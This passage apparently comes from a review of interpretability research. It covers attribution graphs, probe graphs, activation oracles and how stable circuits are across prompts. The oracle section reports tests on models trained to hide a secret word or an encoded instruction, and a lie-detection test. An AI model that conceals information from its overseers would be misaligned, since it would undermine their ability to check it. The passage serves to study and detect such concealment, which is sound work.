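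The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers checked it against the original model. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the original model named other state capitals. When they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features from a similar prompt about Oakland, it answered "Sacramento". These results are good evidence that the model used a representation of the state on this prompt.

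Some tests of a graph are less informative because the way the researchers changed features guaranteed that some effects on other features would match the graph. They therefore consider changes in the model's output the most important evidence.

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose their published examples from these successes, and say that even those graphs capture only a small part of what the model does. In their study of rhyming poems, they found features for planned rhyme words in about half of the poems. In the others, the model may not have planned ahead, or the replacement model may have lacked the right features. A step missing from a graph may therefore still have happened in the model.

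*Circuit Tracing*, the companion paper on the method, traces each graph back from the model's output. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* traces it back from a probe's score instead, to show why the probe gives that score on a particular prompt. The researchers made both kinds of graph for the same prompts and removed the features that appeared in only one of them. These are the results for a toxicity probe on Gemma-2-2B:

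| Features removed | Probe's mean score | Prompts with a different next token |
|---|---|---|
| None | 102.5 | 0% |
| Only in the probe's graph | 41.3 | 0% |
| Only in the output's graph | 101.8 | 100% |

The features behind the probe's score were therefore largely separate from those that determined the next token. But the test covered only one token, and toxicity might affect the rest of the response. The results for truthfulness were less clear. Removing the features found only in the probe's graph lowered the score from 41.9 to 29.8, but it changed the next token for 25% of the prompts. In Llama-3.2-1B, removing such features had almost no effect on the truthfulness probe's score.

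These graphs can also help researchers find shortcuts. One of the most informative features for the truthfulness probe responded to place names, which were common in a dataset with statements such as "The Capital of France is Berlin". The most informative feature for the sentiment probe was about equally active on positive and negative reviews, so it probably detected the type of text rather than the sentiment. A researcher could then test both probes on texts without these clues.

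### Describing an activation in words

Asma Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2024) introduced Patchscopes, a method in which researchers insert an activation into a language model's processing of another prompt and let the model describe it, without extra training. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) instead trained copies of language models to answer questions about inserted activations.

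For example, a researcher runs the original model on a film review and stores the activations of three tokens. The prompt for the oracle contains three placeholders and asks whether the sentiment is positive. Early in the oracle's processing, the researcher changes the activation h at each placeholder to

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖,

where v is one of the stored activations and ‖ ‖ means the length of a vector. This gives the added vector the same length as h, whatever the length of v. The oracle then answers the question.

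Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracles on about a million examples. Some asked about the instructions a model had received, some were yes-or-no classifications, and some asked the oracle to predict the text before or after the activations. They then tested the oracles on models that other training had given hidden information:

| What the oracle had to find | Oracle's accuracy | Comparison |
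|---|---|---|
| A secret word that the model hints at but never says | 21% | 4% for the best earlier method that reads activations |
| A secret instruction that the prompt contains in code | 59% | 52% for the best earlier method that reads activations |
| Facts about invented people, from activations on their names | About 14% | About 5% without training the oracle |

The last row covers three models with public weights. An oracle for Claude 3.5 Haiku reached 35% on the same task. The oracles also did better than untrained models, which were close to chance, on seven classification datasets that the oracles hadn't trained on.

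These results are impressive because the prompts in the first and third tests didn't contain the answers. But most of the oracles' answers in those tests were still wrong. The oracles also weren't trained to express uncertainty, so they often gave answers that were little more than guesses. This is a serious problem for anyone who needs to know about one particular activation.

An oracle can answer many different questions but, like a probe, it depends on its training data. Adding more kinds of training data gave the best results in 10 of 12 combinations of model and test. When Karvonen and colleagues held the total at 400,000 examples, a more varied mix still did better on most tests, so the number of examples doesn't fully explain the gain.

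Training on a wider variety of tasks didn't always help in an earlier study. *Meta-Models* (Costarelli, Allen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a decoder trained on other tasks could detect lies. Its accuracy was about 75% after training on sentiment alone, but about 50% after training on sentiment, emotions and language identification. Each figure is the average of two runs, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

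An oracle can also reconstruct the input text from the activations and work out its answer from that text, which a simple probe is less able to do. If it reconstructs a film review and judges the sentiment itself, a correct answer doesn't show that the original model had represented the sentiment. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) notes that this makes oracles hard to evaluate. The test on invented people avoids the problem because the text contained only a name.

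Researchers have since changed both the inputs and the training data. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) describes a recipe that gives the oracle activations from every layer and trains it on 37.5% questions about the user, 37.5% predictions of surrounding text, 20% predictions of the model's response and 5% predictions of its next reasoning step. The researcher's choice of mix determines what the oracle will be good at finding.

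Even with a better mix, an oracle's failure to mention a concept is weak evidence that the concept is absent from the activation. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes fine-tuned oracles with blind spots for particular concepts, and distinguishes what an activation contains from what an oracle can express.

Oracles' free-text answers can also be too generic to check. According to *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026), about half of them were in one test on safety tasks. Another group reduced false answers by asking for several answers and keeping only those that mostly agreed. This should remove some guesses, but it can't remove a mistake that the oracle makes every time.

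### How much mechanisms vary between inputs

A finding about one input is most useful if the model handles similar inputs the same way. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, tested whether a model does this by tracing a separate circuit for each prompt. In their task, each prompt mentions two people and one of them gives something away, so the model has to name the other. For "Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", the answer is "Kelly".

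In GPT-2, the circuits fell into two groups, depending on whether the answer was the first or second name. When it was the second, the model used a signal that seemed to represent "second item in a parallel pair". When it was the first, the same component relied on more general clues about sentence structure. In Pythia-160M, another small model, the groups depended on the wording of the prompt instead. A researcher who used only one order of names could have described only half of GPT-2's behaviour without realising it. The descriptions of the signals are less certain than the groups, because a language model wrote and judged them.

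Rai and colleagues compared whole sets of prompts. They made 32 variants of four tasks by changing the syntax, complexity or subject matter, and found a circuit for each variant. They then tested whether each circuit also worked on other variants of the same task. The table combines the results for three models:

| Task | Worked in both directions | Worked in one direction | Worked in neither |
|---|---|---|---|
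| Naming the other person | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Completing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |

Fewer than a third of the pairs worked in both directions. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit for naming the first object in a list scored 0.93 on that task but only 0.27 when the prompt asked about the eighth object. A result in only one direction isn't clear evidence of two separate mechanisms, because the mechanism for one variant may include the mechanism for the other.

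Circuits can also have different connections but work the same way. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied how models copy repeated sequences, varying how common the tokens were. They extracted 75 circuits from five models. Circuits for common and rare tokens had different connections, but so did circuits found by repeating the search with equally common tokens. When the researchers tested the circuits on one another's inputs, most of the differences didn't matter. In four of the five models, the connections shared by most of the groups were enough to achieve at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

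They also checked that their tests could detect a real difference. They trained small models to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, and confirmed that six of these models used different components for each rule. The tests found the difference in all six.

Makou and colleagues' results fit the last row of Rai and colleagues' table, where every circuit for completing sequences worked on the other variants. The two studies don't contradict each other, because copying seems to use much the same mechanism across inputs, while the mechanisms for the other tasks, especially naming the other person, vary more. In both studies, testing a circuit on other inputs was more informative than comparing lists of connections.

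How much the important parts vary between examples also depends on the size of the parts. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) found the most important 10% of parts for each of 1,000 examples per task, then measured what share of these parts were important in at least half of the examples. With one common method, the median share was 88.6% for large components, such as whole blocks of neurons, but only 3.9% for single neurons.

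The high figure doesn't mean the researchers had found a stable mechanism for each task. Removing the large components important for one task did only 0.7 points more damage to that task than removing those important for another task. Many of these components seem to be useful for almost everything the model does. The circuits also depended more on the method than on the task. Two methods applied to the same task gave circuits with an overlap of 0.23, where 1 means identical, while one method applied to two different tasks gave an overlap of 0.56.

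Small decisions in the analysis can also have large effects. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026), two versions of a model seemed to share many important attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. But many heads had equal scores, and when the researchers chose among these at random, the overlap fell to about 0.03.

Findings from single inputs therefore depend on the dataset in a new way, because they depend on which inputs are chosen. Geiger and colleagues used only examples that BERT had classified correctly, and Franco and colleagues traced only prompts that the model had completed correctly. Neither study shows how the model arrives at a wrong answer, which is often what people most want explained.

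Studying a few more inputs gives only limited evidence that a mechanism is general. If a mechanism operated on only 74% of prompts, it would still operate on all ten prompts in a random sample about 5% of the time. This calculation doesn't apply when researchers publish their clearest examples, because those aren't chosen at random.
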